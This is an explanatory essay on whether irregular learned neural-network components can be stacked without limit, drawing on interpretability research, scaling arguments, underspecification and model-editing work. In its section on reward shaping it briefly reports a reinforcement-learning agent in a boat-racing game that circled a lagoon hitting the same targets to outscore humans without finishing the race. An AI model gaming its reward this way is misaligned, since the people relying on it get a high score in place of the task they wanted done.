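# Whether irregular learned components can be stacked into arbitrarily capable AI systems

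## The argument that learned parts cannot be stacked without limit

Most current artificial intelligence (AI) systems are neural networks, mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable settings. A computer tunes those settings on examples until the outputs are good enough, and nobody decides in advance what each piece of the finished network will do. One line of criticism holds that parts produced this way are irregular and fit together badly, so building ever more capable systems out of them must bring shrinking gains, and perhaps eventually none. The criticism rests on a comparison with ordinary engineering, where builders can add floor upon floor to a tower because they know the size and strength of every part.

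### Networks, layers and training

A neural network consists of simple units called nodes. Each node takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and puts the sum through a fixed formula (the activation function) to produce one number. Nodes sit in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs to the next. Engineers choose the number of layers, the connections and the activation function. But as Boiten explains in *Does current AI represent a dead end*, the network's functionality comes almost entirely from training, which means changing the weights until the outputs meet some objective on a set of example data. Boiten is a professor of cyber security who spent his first 20 years of research on mathematical methods for showing that software does what it should.

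Training works by reducing the loss, a measure of prediction error. The usual method is gradient descent, in which the computer works out whether to raise or lower each weight slightly to reduce the loss, adjusts all the weights accordingly, and repeats. *Neural Networks I*, a university lecture (Gardos, 2026), introduces this process as an extension of regression, which fits a line to data points. Neural networks apply the same principle at a far larger scale.

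A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the true next token, so a probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.69, and one in a hundred gives about 4.6. The model produces whole passages by repeatedly predicting a token and adding it to the text. A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. An agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. It chooses an action, such as running a program or opening a file, receives the result as text, and chooses again until the task ends.

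Nearly all large language models use a network design called the transformer, and one feature of it matters a great deal for any argument about stacking. In older designs each layer replaced the numbers it received. A transformer layer adds to them. Write x(l) for the vector (the list of numbers) that reaches layer l at one position in the text, and f_l for the computation that layer l performs. Then

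$$x(l+1) = x(l) + f_l(x(l))$$

The running vector x is the residual stream. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) credits the term to Elhage and colleagues, whose paper is Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Inside each layer, f_l has two parts that run one after the other. An attention part brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward part then works on each position separately. Applying the equation over and over, from the initial vector x(0) up through L layers, gives

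$$x(L) = x(0) + f_0(x(0)) + f_1(x(1)) + \dots + f_{L-1}(x(L-1))$$

so the final state is the starting vector plus everything the layers have written. A last step, which *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out, rescales that final vector, multiplies it by a matrix to get one score for every token in the vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities.

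*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the stream as a communication channel, where each layer reads from the stream, does a local computation and writes the result back. Unlike a brick in a stack, a layer can contribute nothing (f_l is zero) and the layers above will still receive everything that earlier layers wrote. But a mistake that a layer writes into the stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Each layer also works on a vector that every earlier layer has altered, so the layers do build on one another.

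### Designed parts and learned parts

A brickmaker works to a stated size, and the building plan uses a slightly larger one to allow for mortar. Firing shrinks and distorts bricks a little, and the mortar joints take up the difference. A bricklayer therefore needs to know the size and tolerance of the bricks but nothing about their insides.

A logic gate, the elementary part of a digital computer, must meet a stricter guarantee. Its inputs and outputs are voltages, with a low range standing for 0 and a high range for 1. The designer guarantees that if the inputs fall within the valid ranges, the outputs will fall within narrower ones. Because each gate outputs a cleaner signal than it has to accept, engineers can chain enormous numbers of gates without noise accumulating. Gates made only of diodes and resistors lack this property. A silicon diode takes about 0.6 volts off a high signal at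 every OR gate, nothing in the circuit restores it, and even special designs only sometimes work with two stages. Diodes are regular manufactured parts with data sheets, so regular parts can still stack badly, and tall stacks of gates became possible because the signal is restored at each stage.

Software is the third example. A specification states in advance what a component must do on every permitted input. For example, a sorting function must take any list of numbers and return the same numbers in ascending order. A programmer who trusts this specification can use the function without reading its code. Boiten calls the general property compositionality, meaning that people can understand the whole from what the parts do and how they combine. It lets teams build and check parts separately, then reuse them as black boxes.

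Learned parts have no such history. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, says that ordinary programs do things because a human programmed them in, whereas generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built", a phrase he takes from his co-founder Chris Olah. *Why does gradient descent matter?*, part of the online material for *If Anyone Builds It*, a book on the dangers of superintelligent AI, states more bluntly that engineers who want a new ability get "a mostly-working answer stumbled over by a simple optimizer".

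A component here is any learned piece that does identifiable work, whether a circuit or layer inside a network, a skill, a single reasoning step or a whole model in a larger system. It is irregular if training, not a designer, determined its exact behaviour and boundaries. Stacking means feeding the output of some components into others to build something more capable.

### The premises and the two conclusions

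With those terms the argument goes as follows.

1. The components of modern AI systems come from training.
2. Components that come from training are irregular.
3. Nobody can cut irregular components to specification.
4. When irregular components feed into one another, mismatches and errors grow with the height of the stack.
5. Therefore returns from further stacking diminish, or stop.

Few dispute the first premise. The second is true almost by definition if "irregular" means only that a part was learned rather than designed, but that reading gives the argument little support, since a learned part could still be accurate and cleanly bounded. The argument needs the stronger claim that learned parts are uneven or blurred in ways that matter where they join. There is some evidence for this at the level of whole models. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* summarises findings that general-purpose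 models can excel in complex contexts and still fail at counting objects. Whether the parts inside a network are similarly uneven is a separate empirical question.

The third premise also depends on how strict the standard is. A specification covers every permitted input, and few people would claim to have proved that a large language model meets one. But a brick only has to be close enough to its nominal size for the mortar to absorb the difference, and a learned part might similarly stay within a workable tolerance even if no one can prove that it does.

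The argument depends mostly on its fourth premise, which does not follow from the other three. Errors accumulate in a chain of diode gates but not in a chain of restoring gates, so whether they accumulate depends on what happens where the parts connect. Bricks are also made before anyone knows which ones will sit side by side, whereas gradient descent adjusts all the layers of a network together to reduce a single loss. A bad fit between two layers raises the loss, so training tends to reduce it. The result may resemble a dry-stone wall, in which each irregular stone suits the gap it fills. This reply is weaker when people train whole models separately and then join them.

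Boiten comes closer to the full argument than most critics. He argues that current AI systems have no internal structure that relates meaningfully to what they do, so engineers cannot develop their parts separately or reuse them. Retraining to fix one fault can introduce others elsewhere that are hard to find. He expects exponential increases in data and effort to bring "modest increases in impressive plausibility but no foundational increase in reliability", though he adds that he would be happy to be proved wrong. He does not supply the fourth premise. He objects that nobody can verify such systems piece by piece, which is a serious problem for anyone responsible for them, but a system can work well even if its makers cannot show that it will.

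His forecast also treats two different conclusions as one. The weaker is that returns diminish, so each addition to the stack brings less than the one before. The stronger is that there is a ceiling, a level of capability that no amount of stacking will pass. Returns can diminish with or without a ceiling. If successive gains are 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the total never exceeds 2. If they are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total eventually passes any number, though it takes 12,367 terms to pass 10. Evidence of diminishing returns, including evidence from scaling laws (fitted formulas that give loss as a function of model size, data or compute), is therefore not by itself evidence of a ceiling.

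In practice, steeply diminishing returns can stop a builder as surely as a hard limit. The north half of the Monadnock Building in Chicago, finished in 1891, rises 215 feet on load-bearing walls, which are made of regular bricks and are six feet thick at the bottom. Thicker walls could have carried more floors, but they would have taken up too much of the space the owners meant to rent, so this was the greatest height that made economic sense.

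Some writers argue for the strong conclusion on grounds unrelated to how parts fit together. Bui (2025), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, draws on philosophy of mind, neuroscience and learning theory to argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) cannot emerge from current neural networks "regardless of scale". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Breaking news*, argues that neural networks have trouble generalizing beyond the region around their training examples, that there will always be outliers, and that language models will therefore never be reliable. Either claim could be right even if irregular parts stack perfectly well, and neither supports the fourth premise.

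### Rao's bricks and reinforced concrete

The writer Venkatesh Rao uses the building comparison in his 2024 essay "Massed Muddler Intelligence" to criticize what he calls monolithic scaling, the training of ever larger single models on ever more data and compute. He thinks this approach is "doomed" and compares it to building the Burj Khalifa, the Dubai skyscraper, with brick and mortar. The bricks are large models with a thin wrapping of application software. A 2,500-foot tower needs reinforced concrete, and Rao thinks agents are the equivalent material for AI.

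Rao's stated reason for expecting failure is that moving data and managing memory, "already cripplingly hard" at present scale, will become insurmountable. He does not make the numbered argument, because he never says that the bricks are irregular or that errors compound as the stack gets taller. He does raise inscrutability, but on a different point. Researchers in the 1990s coordinated groups of software agents by giving each one explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, and Rao doubts that such tidy scaffolding can work for a modern model, whose input-output behaviour he calls "fundamentally inscrutable". He offers this as a reason to join models in a new way, not as a reason why they cannot be joined.

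Rao proposes "muddler" agents, which work by local trial and error in real time instead of planning everything beforehand. The name comes from Charles Lindblom's account of how people get through complicated policy problems. Rao also appeals to biology, where large animals are made of many cells, never one giant cell. He argues that agents can combine only if each behaves stably and predictably toward the others, however soft its interior. This comes close to denying the fourth premise for whole models, since models with irregular insides could then be stacked as long as their boundaries were dependable. But Rao offers this as a vision, admits that he has no blueprint, and describes himself as an armchair philosopher with some adjacent engineering credentials. He also concedes that "monolithic" may caricature what AI companies are doing.

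The limit set by data movement can at least be estimated. Rao wrote that failure would come at a scale "we are fast approaching" but gave no figure. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, built a theoretical model of a three-month training run spread over many chips. Under their baseline assumptions, the chips begin to spend much of their time waiting for data once a run exceeds about 10²⁸ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), roughly a hundred times the largest run at the time of writing. At the growth rate they used, training runs would reach that size in about three years. In their model, runs above about 10³¹ operations are infeasible because signal delays leave too little time. The chips have to wait because each layer needs the output of the layer below, and each batch of training examples needs the previous batch to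 finish. Bigger batches, or models with fewer and wider layers, could allow much larger runs, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph warn that both may be hard to achieve.

Rao had a point about the engineering, and the barrier was close. But it does not depend on the shapes of learned parts. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph represent each layer as matrix multiplications of a given size, and their calculation does not use what the weights have learned. A network of flawless, fully specified parts with the same dimensions would reach the same barrier at the same point.

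### Layers, skills, steps and models

Rao is pessimistic about one kind of stacking and hopeful about another. These views are consistent because "stacking" can refer to at least four different activities.

Layers stack inside a single network, where the residual stream connects them and training shapes them all together. Skills stack when a task requires several abilities at once. For example, a word problem in French requires reading French, setting up an equation and doing the arithmetic. There is no visible interface between these skills, and it is an open question where one ends and the next begins. Reasoning steps stack in a chain of thought or an agent's run, where each step takes the text from earlier steps as input. Whole models stack when one model's output goes to another, as when one model writes a program and a second reviews it.

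A limit on one of these need not limit the others. A network with 80 layers can carry out at most 80 layers of consecutive computation before it produces a token. But if it writes down an intermediate result, the same 80 layers can run again with that result as input, so a shortage of layers need not cap the number of steps. If long chains of steps go wrong, a second model or an ordinary program may be able to check each step before the next begins. An agent can also write conventional software, which gives the larger system some parts that have specifications. Boiten is pessimistic about the insides of neural networks, but he accepts whole AI systems as components of larger ones, within limited scopes where people can reliably detect and manage their errors.

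Faults in one kind of stacking can also affect another. The same layers produce every step in a chain of thought, so a fault in them may recur at each step, and a second copy of the model may miss the resulting error for the same reason that the first copy made it. To establish the strong conclusion for AI systems in general, a critic would therefore have to show that all four kinds of stacking have limits, or that a limit on one also limits the others.

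## What shape learned components take inside a network

The second premise is that learned components are irregular, which researchers can check by looking inside networks. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out what computations a trained network performs, have found both irregular and orderly structure, often in the same model. How much of each they report depends heavily on what they count as a component.

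### Features, superposition and circuits

The obvious candidate for a part is the single node, or neuron, and it is a poor one. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, so a description of what one neuron does often comes out as a list with no common thread. Most interpretability researchers look instead for features, which are directions in the space of vectors that a layer can produce. The usual working assumption is the linear representation hypothesis, which *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) states formally. If the concepts C₁ to Cₙ are present, and the network has a vector cᵢ for each of them, then its hidden state is their sum:

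$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i$$

The dot product of h with a feature's direction measures that feature, and the measurement is exact if all the directions are perpendicular. But a vector of d numbers allows only d perpendicular directions, and language models seem to use far more features than that. They can do so through superposition, in which the directions are only nearly perpendicular. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with d, but features stored this way interfere with one another.

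A plane has room for only two perpendicular arrows, but three arrows of length 1 fit at 120 degrees to each other, with a dot product of −1/2 between each pair. If only the first feature is present, the three readings are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. An activation function that turns negative numbers into zero changes these to 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If the first two features are present, the same function gives 1/2, 1/2 and 0, so the right features appear at half strength. If all three are present, the arrows cancel and every reading is zero. Superposition therefore works as long as few features are present at once. It works much better in wide networks, because for random directions in d dimensions, with k other features present at full strength, the typical interference is about √(k/d), or 0.1 when d is 10,000 and k is 100.

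A network can look chaotic neuron by neuron and still have clean features. Engineered machines can also look disordered when examined part by part. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated MOS 6502, the microprocessor from an early Atari games console. They recorded from its transistors and disabled them one at a time, but learned little about how the chip works, although people had designed every part of it.

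A circuit is a set of features, with the connections between them, that does an identifiable job. Researchers usually start by collecting the inputs that activate a feature most strongly, then trace the large weights that lead into it from earlier layers. The stricter test is to delete an activation, or swap in its value from a different input, and see whether the output changes as it should if the proposed circuit is right. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues traced weights this way in InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories. They found a detector for dog heads that takes its input from detectors for eyes, snout, fur and tongue, and a detector for cars that combines windows, wheels and car bodies in the right positions. The network uses the same edge detectors in its early layers to recognize many objects.

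### Two networks that draw the same skull

The most direct evidence of irregularity comes from a much smaller setting. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of networks that produce the same output but have very different internal structures. One network in each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor picked one or more of 15 images as parents, and the software mutated the underlying networks to produce the next generation. Visitors had no set target and followed whatever looked interesting, and abstract blobs eventually turned into butterflies, cars and a skull.

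Each picture is the complete output of one small network, run on every pixel. The network takes a pixel's coordinates x and y and its distance from the centre, and returns a hue, a saturation and a brightness. Colouring each pixel by how strongly any one neuron inside the network responds there gives a full map of that neuron's behaviour. Nobody can do this for a language model, which has far too many possible inputs.

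Kumar and colleagues rewrote the evolved skull network in ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then trained the same architecture from random weights, using gradient descent to match the skull image pixel by pixel. The resulting image looks identical to the original.

The two networks have almost nothing in common internally. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. Separate neurons correspond to the outline of the skull, the eyes, the nose and the mouth, and the whole picture is made from only 24 distinct patterns. In the trained copy, the maps show a patchwork of fine, lopsided patterns, and the two sides do not match until the output layer, after 12 layers that make no use of the symmetry.

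The researchers also swept single weights through a range of values, holding the rest fixed and redrawing the picture each time. In the evolved network, one weight controlled how far the mouth opened, and another made the skull wink. In the trained copy, every weight produced meaningless distortion. The group says it chose sweeps to show both networks at their best, and it released the full set, which lets readers check for cherry-picking.

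Kumar and colleagues call the copy's internal structure a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because information about one concept sits in several disconnected pieces, and entangled because things that should be independent affect each other. They compare it to spaghetti code, full of logic copied and pasted with small changes. The evolved network comes close to the opposite, a unified factored representation, which has one mechanism for each regularity and keeps unrelated ones apart. They also tested whether the copy was orderly along some other set of axes, as superposition might suggest. It still looked disorganised when they changed the axes and when they moved the weights in random directions. The pattern recurred with two other pictures and with a more standard activation function.

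Gradient descent does not seem to be the only cause of this disorder. In an earlier experiment by Woolley and Stanley, evolution given a Picbreeder image as a fixed target produced networks with more neurons and connections than the originals, which hints at the same problem. Gradient descent can also produce more regular networks than it did here. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) obtained visibly more regular internal structure by adding a second objective to the training. Without such help, disorder may be the more likely outcome. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) argues this because unified factored solutions are rare among all the representations that solve a given problem.

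The task is a bigger reason for caution, because the copy trained on every pixel and had nothing left to generalize to. Drawing the two sides of the skull separately did not raise its loss. A language model constantly processes sentences that were not in its training data, and a mechanism that works for many of them lowers the loss more than one that works for a few. Kumar and colleagues make a similar point. They suggest, without testing it, that a network that had to draw trillions of skulls might eventually represent symmetry once, or might just become more fractured as its loss improved.

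### From the skull to language models

For large models, they present their claim as a hypothesis. Their evidence is mostly that models' behaviour changes when it should not. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, correctly totalled 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but wrongly answered 10 in all three when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4o could replace numbers at given positions in a list but failed at the same task with words. Its image generator could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but not an ape's. These differences are what one would expect if the models had learned each ability several times over in separate pieces.

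That is suggestive, but three trials are few, and other explanations fit as well. A single counting mechanism might receive a worse input when the objects are animals, which would produce the same final answer. Kumar and colleagues point out that later improvement doesn't settle the matter either. GPT-4 no longer makes the chicken mistake, which could mean either that its counting has become unified or that extra training has patched the gap. Because a network can be correct on every input and still be fractured, as the skull shows, the hypothesis is very hard to test from behaviour alone, and testing it properly requires examining circuits.

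### Arithmetic from many narrow rules

Addition is a good test because it has a short, general method that children learn at school. In 2024, Nikankin and colleagues looked for the circuits that language models used for simple sums. They found a sparse set of neurons that each implement a narrow rule, rather than the general method. For example, one rule responds only when a number falls within a certain range, and then makes certain answers more likely. No single rule was reliable, but together they accounted for most of the models' correct answers.

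A year later, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how a Claude model added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the size of the answer, combining something near 40 with something near 50 to get something near 92. Another determined that the answer must end in 5, because one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. Together they gave 95. Nobody would design an adder like this, but the combination works because the estimate only has to be good enough to pick out one number ending in 5. The model also used the last-digit pathway to predict the year of a citation from a journal's volume number. Such reuse across quite different contexts would not be expected from the fractured picture.

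Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found a tidier structure in three mid-sized open models, which represent numbers along a helix and appear to add by combining rotations. The same helix also plays a part in subtraction and other operations. Arithmetic in language models is therefore a mixture of rules of thumb and a compact mathematical trick, and researchers have found both in models of similar size.

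Othello is a similar case. A transformer trained only on lists of legal moves developed an internal record of the board. Closer study found that many local rules maintained this record, which had at first looked like a learned model of the game, whereas a person who knows Othello uses one rule for the whole board. Kumar and colleagues quote one of the local rules, which assigns B4, C4 and D4 to the opponent when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied.

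### Lookup tables of shallow circuits

Findings like these have encouraged a broader view that a language model resembles a vast lookup table whose entries are small circuits. On this view, each circuit is shallow, meaning that it takes few consecutive steps. Superposition packs in far more circuits than there are neurons, and another shallow process selects which ones to run. The architecture limits depth. GPT-3's vectors are 12,288 numbers long, and adding up that many products in pairs takes 14 rounds, so each layer contributes only some tens of consecutive steps to producing a token. One openly speculative guess is that a model with a trillion weights has under a quadrillion circuits.

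The account fits some behaviour. Models stuck on a problem often try one strategy after another and make little use of what the last failure revealed. Its supporters also use it to predict that training will keep bringing some gains, but that current methods will level off before producing anything wildly superhuman.

Critics who accept much of the description reject the forecast, and their arguments are stronger. People can build any program from logic gates, which are as shallow as a circuit can be, so shallow parts do not by themselves limit the whole. Attention also lets later positions read the internal states of earlier positions, in the layers below, and these states hold much more than ten bits of information. This contradicts one version of the forecast, which assumes that a model can pass only one token, about ten bits, from each step to the next. The account also barely covers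 long chains of thought, where the same circuits run thousands of times on their own results, and even its supporters concede that this might make the whole argument moot.

### Skalse's case and the reply from brains

Joar Skalse's *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling* gives the most careful sceptical case. Skalse wrote it soon after ChatGPT appeared, as a collection of other people's arguments, and says that none of them strongly refutes the view that scaling will lead to AGI. He disputes the inference that scale must eventually produce intelligence because prediction keeps improving with scale and good enough prediction of text would require intelligence. A table that stored all of its training text would also keep improving as the text grew, but nobody expects it to become intelligent. The important properties of a method are how much data it needs and how well it works outside that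 data. He adds that many methods can solve only part of a problem. For example, decision trees reach 45% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, but no one can get them to 99%.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that thought needs representations with a grammar, because anyone who can think of a blue block on a red block can also think of a red block on a blue one. Skalse finds this conclusion suspiciously strong, but he also doubts that gradient descent naturally arrives at such structures. He separates memorizing from understanding, and his best example is a network that has to copy its input. A fully connected network trained only on odd binary numbers, which all end in 1, will learn to output a final 1. It will not reliably copy even numbers, because "output n equals input n" has no simple form in such a network. His other main example is that GPT-3 could play chess but could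 not solve a maze described in words, which is weak evidence about current models because GPT-3 dates from 2020.

In the discussion that followed, Skalse suggested that a language model might be "a truly massive ensemble of simple heuristics" that is good at producing text but doesn't reason as people do. He compared it to an enormous random forest, a method that averages many decision trees, and thought few people would expect AGI from a random forest.

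The reply was that most of these arguments apply equally well to people. Brains consist of neurons with finite wiring, and it is no more obvious how firing rates could represent a grammar than how matrix multiplications could. People forget things, and they navigate three dimensions easily but would struggle in ten, which suggests they rely on heuristics for familiar space more than on a general method. If human intelligence is a large collection of rough tricks, then finding rough tricks in a network is not evidence of a limit on what it can do.

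Skalse answered that nobody knows how brains acquire their wiring, but that it is probably not by gradient descent, so brains might contain structures that networks never learn. This is a fair point, but it means that being an ensemble of heuristics no longer counts against a network. The question becomes whether training produces an ensemble that extends well to new cases, which has to be measured.

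### Evidence of order

The strongest case that learned components are regular comes from people who see deep learning (the training of many-layered networks) as a form of program synthesis. They argue that training amounts to a search for simple programs that explain the data. A program here is a solution built from small operations that each use only a few inputs.

Their best example is a phenomenon called grokking. Sheppard and colleagues show a typical case, in which a small transformer learns division modulo 97, a kind of clock arithmetic. It fits its training examples in under 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on held-out examples stays near zero for tens of thousands more steps, until it gets nearly all of them right at around step 79,000.

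Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out in 2023 what a network of this kind had learned in order to add numbers modulo 113. It places each number on circles, so that adding two numbers means adding angles. For inputs a and b it then scores each possible answer c by a sum of terms of the form

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

for a handful of whole numbers k. Take a = 70 and b = 60, where the correct answer is 17 because 130 − 113 = 17. For c = 17 every cosine equals 1. For c = 18 the term with k = 1 is 0.998, which barely separates the two answers, but the term with k = 40 is about −0.61, and a few such terms together leave the right answer well ahead. Nobody told the network about trigonometry or picked its values of k. By the definition used here it is an irregular component, and yet it is correct on all or nearly all of its possible inputs. Nanda and colleagues also found that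 the structure forms gradually, well before accuracy on new examples jumps.

A network large enough to memorize random labels on images will generalize well when the same training uses the true labels. This also supports the synthesis view, because it means something in training favours patterns over memorization when there are patterns to find. But the fully worked-out examples are tiny, and nobody has yet said precisely what a program is in a space of continuously adjustable weights, where there may be no clear boundary between one mechanism and another. Supporters admit that the clean cases could be exceptions.

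Two newer results concern the residual stream, which each layer of a transformer reads from and writes to. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports that when data comes from several separate sources, small transformers trained only on next-token prediction represent each source in its own part of the stream. The study predicted in advance how many dimensions they would use. This separation is close to the factored ideal that the copied skull lacked, although its extension to large models remains a conjecture.

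The other result does concern a large model. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked inside Anthropic's Claude models for representations that many circuits share. They measured how a small change to the stream at layer ℓ and position t would shift the final vector at that position and every later one, and averaged the result over positions and a thousand prompts:

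$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \quad t' \ge t$$

Multiplying an intermediate vector by this matrix and then applying the model's usual last step gives a ranked list of the words that the vector makes the model more likely to produce. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, for instance, the lists from the middle layers included "halfway" and "done", though neither word was in the prompt or the answer.

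Weights in the layers before and after link more broadly to the vectors that this method identifies than to other vectors, as one would expect of a common format that many circuits write and read. When the researchers suppressed these representations, the model still wrote fluently and parsed its input but struggled with more complex internal reasoning. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares these representations to the small part of human brain activity that people can describe and control, as distinct from the activity that keeps people upright and turns shapes into words.

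This order is limited. Most of the model's features lie outside the shared set, and the set plays its role only in some layers. Results from roughly the first third of the layers are noisy and mostly unreadable. The method finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens. The coordinates also drift from layer to layer, so each layer needs its own matrix and no single standard covers the whole network. Still, the result is evidence that training can produce a shared interface that nobody specified.

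### Whether irregular insides make irregular interfaces

At least some learned components are irregular in the stronger sense that the second premise needs. Networks contain duplicated mechanisms, overlapping features, and rules that work only within a limited range. They also contain compact algorithms and detectors that many circuits use. No one has measured how much of a large model belongs to each kind, and the few well-studied circuits are a poor sample because clean circuits are the easiest to explain.

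For stacking, though, a component's output matters more than its internal arrangement. The copied skull is the clearest case. Its internals are disordered but its output is right at every pixel, so a component that used only the output would work the same with either the copy or the evolved network. The disorder appears when someone changes a weight. That matters for editing the network or teaching it something new, which is the main concern of Kumar and colleagues, but it does not make the unaltered network a worse component. Superposition is similar, since an activation function can remove small amounts of interference, much as a logic gate removes small errors in a voltage.

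A network's patchwork of learned components does show in its behavior when no component covers an input, as when GPT-3 went from counting pencils to counting chickens. Whether irregular components produce irregular interfaces therefore depends largely on the inputs. Layers trained together work well together on familiar text. The fourth premise is more likely to hold when people join separately trained models, or when a long chain of reasoning reaches material the training data didn't cover.

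## Whether learned components can be made to specification

People judge components by at least three standards, and the third premise, that nobody can make irregular components to specification, may hold under one but not another.

### Three standards for a part

Programmers usually want an exact specification, under which a sorting function that fails on one list in a million is broken.

A brickmaker works to something looser, a statistical tolerance. The part must stay within a stated margin on all but a small fraction ε of the inputs from a stated source P:

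$$\Pr_{x \sim P}\left[f(x)\ \text{is outside the margin}\right] \le \varepsilon$$

A builder can estimate a learned component's failure rate by testing it on a sample of inputs. If the component passes all of n independent tests, its true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so 3,000 passes with no failures support a claim of at most one failure in a thousand. Sampling can't show that the component meets its specification on every permitted input when there are too many to test them all.

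Shaping by reward is the loosest standard. A person or a program scores what the model does, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, without anyone stating the correct output. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used about 900 human judgements, each a choice between two short clips, to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. They also spent two hours writing a formula to reward a good backflip, but the robot trained with it did a less elegant flip. But a score can reward the wrong behaviour. OpenAI trained an agent to maximise its score in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets. It scored about 20% more than human players without finishing the race.

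### What a good test score leaves open

Ordinary training often produces components that meet a statistical tolerance on inputs like those they were tested on, but it gives little assurance about other inputs. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data (examples not used in training).

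One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic. Infected people pass on the disease at a rate β and stay infectious for D days on average. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D per day, so early case counts determine only that difference. The pairs β = 0.6, D = 2 and β = 0.2, D = 10 both give a growth rate of 0.1 and fit the early data equally well. But the first epidemic peaks with about 1.5% of the population infected at once, and the second with about 15%. A fitting program could return either pair, depending on where it starts its search.

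Large networks have the same problem. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the same pictures with the same settings. The copies differed only in their random seed, which determines the starting weights, among other things. On the ordinary test set they averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test pictures, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The wider spread is the evidence of underspecification, since nothing in the training data favoured the copies that did better on pixelated pictures, and a copy's accuracy on the ordinary test set did little to predict its accuracy on the pixelated one. The lower average shows only that pixelated pictures are harder to classify.

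The same group trained ten networks to diagnose eye disease from photographs of the retina. Two of them had nearly identical calibration (the match between confidence and accuracy) on the four types of camera in the training data, but clearly differed on a fifth type. A component that relied on their confidence figures could have worked equally well with either network on the original cameras, then worked worse with one of them on the new type.

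If models with the same ordinary accuracy differ on pixelated pictures, a builder can test them on these and keep the best one, or add pixelated pictures to the training data. D'Amour and colleagues think such requirements need not reduce ordinary accuracy, though they also found the problem in a larger, more accurate image model. The builder also has to think of the requirement before testing or training for it.

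### Models built on other models' errors

Joining models creates a further difficulty that tests of a single model will miss. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), which draws on Google engineers' experience of running such systems, describes a problem called entanglement and sums it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If one input to a model changes, retraining may alter the weight the model gives to all the others.

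A model can also become entangled with another model that uses its output. Suppose a delivery company's model A always predicts driving times 10 minutes too low. Another team trains model B to predict arrival times from A's output, and B learns from past deliveries to add 10 minutes. For a 30-minute drive, A outputs 20 and B correctly outputs 30. If the first team then fixes A so that it outputs 30, B still adds 10 and customers see 40, so the fix has made the system less accurate.

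Sculley and colleagues call a chain of models a correction cascade when each model learns a small correction to the one before. Such a chain can reach an improvement deadlock, where making any single model more accurate makes the whole system worse. If model B corrects model A, a team can keep an update to A from disrupting B by freezing the old version of A until B's owners have tested the new one, but then it has to maintain two versions, one of them out of date. The team can also give A the information it needs to make the corrections itself, or build a separate model instead of correcting A.

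The delivery system worked until somebody changed a part, so entanglement mainly makes stacks hard to repair and improve. It does not show that taller stacks must fail. Ordinary software has the same problem, since programmers often come to rely on undocumented quirks in each other's code. According to Sculley and colleagues, the problem is worse with learned parts because people use machine learning precisely where they cannot write the desired behaviour down in ordinary code. B's team could build only against A's past behaviour, because A had no stated specification.

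### Editing a single fact

If a component is out of tolerance, the repair that would take the least work is to change only the faulty behaviour. Researchers have tried hardest to do this with learned facts.

Many editing methods treat a matrix W in a feed-forward part as a store of associations. An incoming vector k, which might stand for the footballer Lionel Messi, produces an outgoing vector Wk that carries facts about him. To make a chosen input k* produce a new output v*, the simplest change is

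$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk^*)\,k^{*\top}}{k^{*\top}k^*}$$

Multiplying W' by k* gives exactly v*. For any other input k, the output shifts by the same correction multiplied by the overlap between k and k*, (k*·k)/(k*·k*). An input perpendicular to k* is unaffected, but one with an overlap of 0.1 receives a tenth of the correction. Small overlaps are common because of superposition. If 1,000 edits each overlap an unrelated input by 0.1, and their corrections are equally large and point in random directions, the total disturbance is about 0.1 × √1000, or roughly 3, times the size of one full correction. ROME, an influential method from 2022, modifies this formula to reduce the effect on common inputs.

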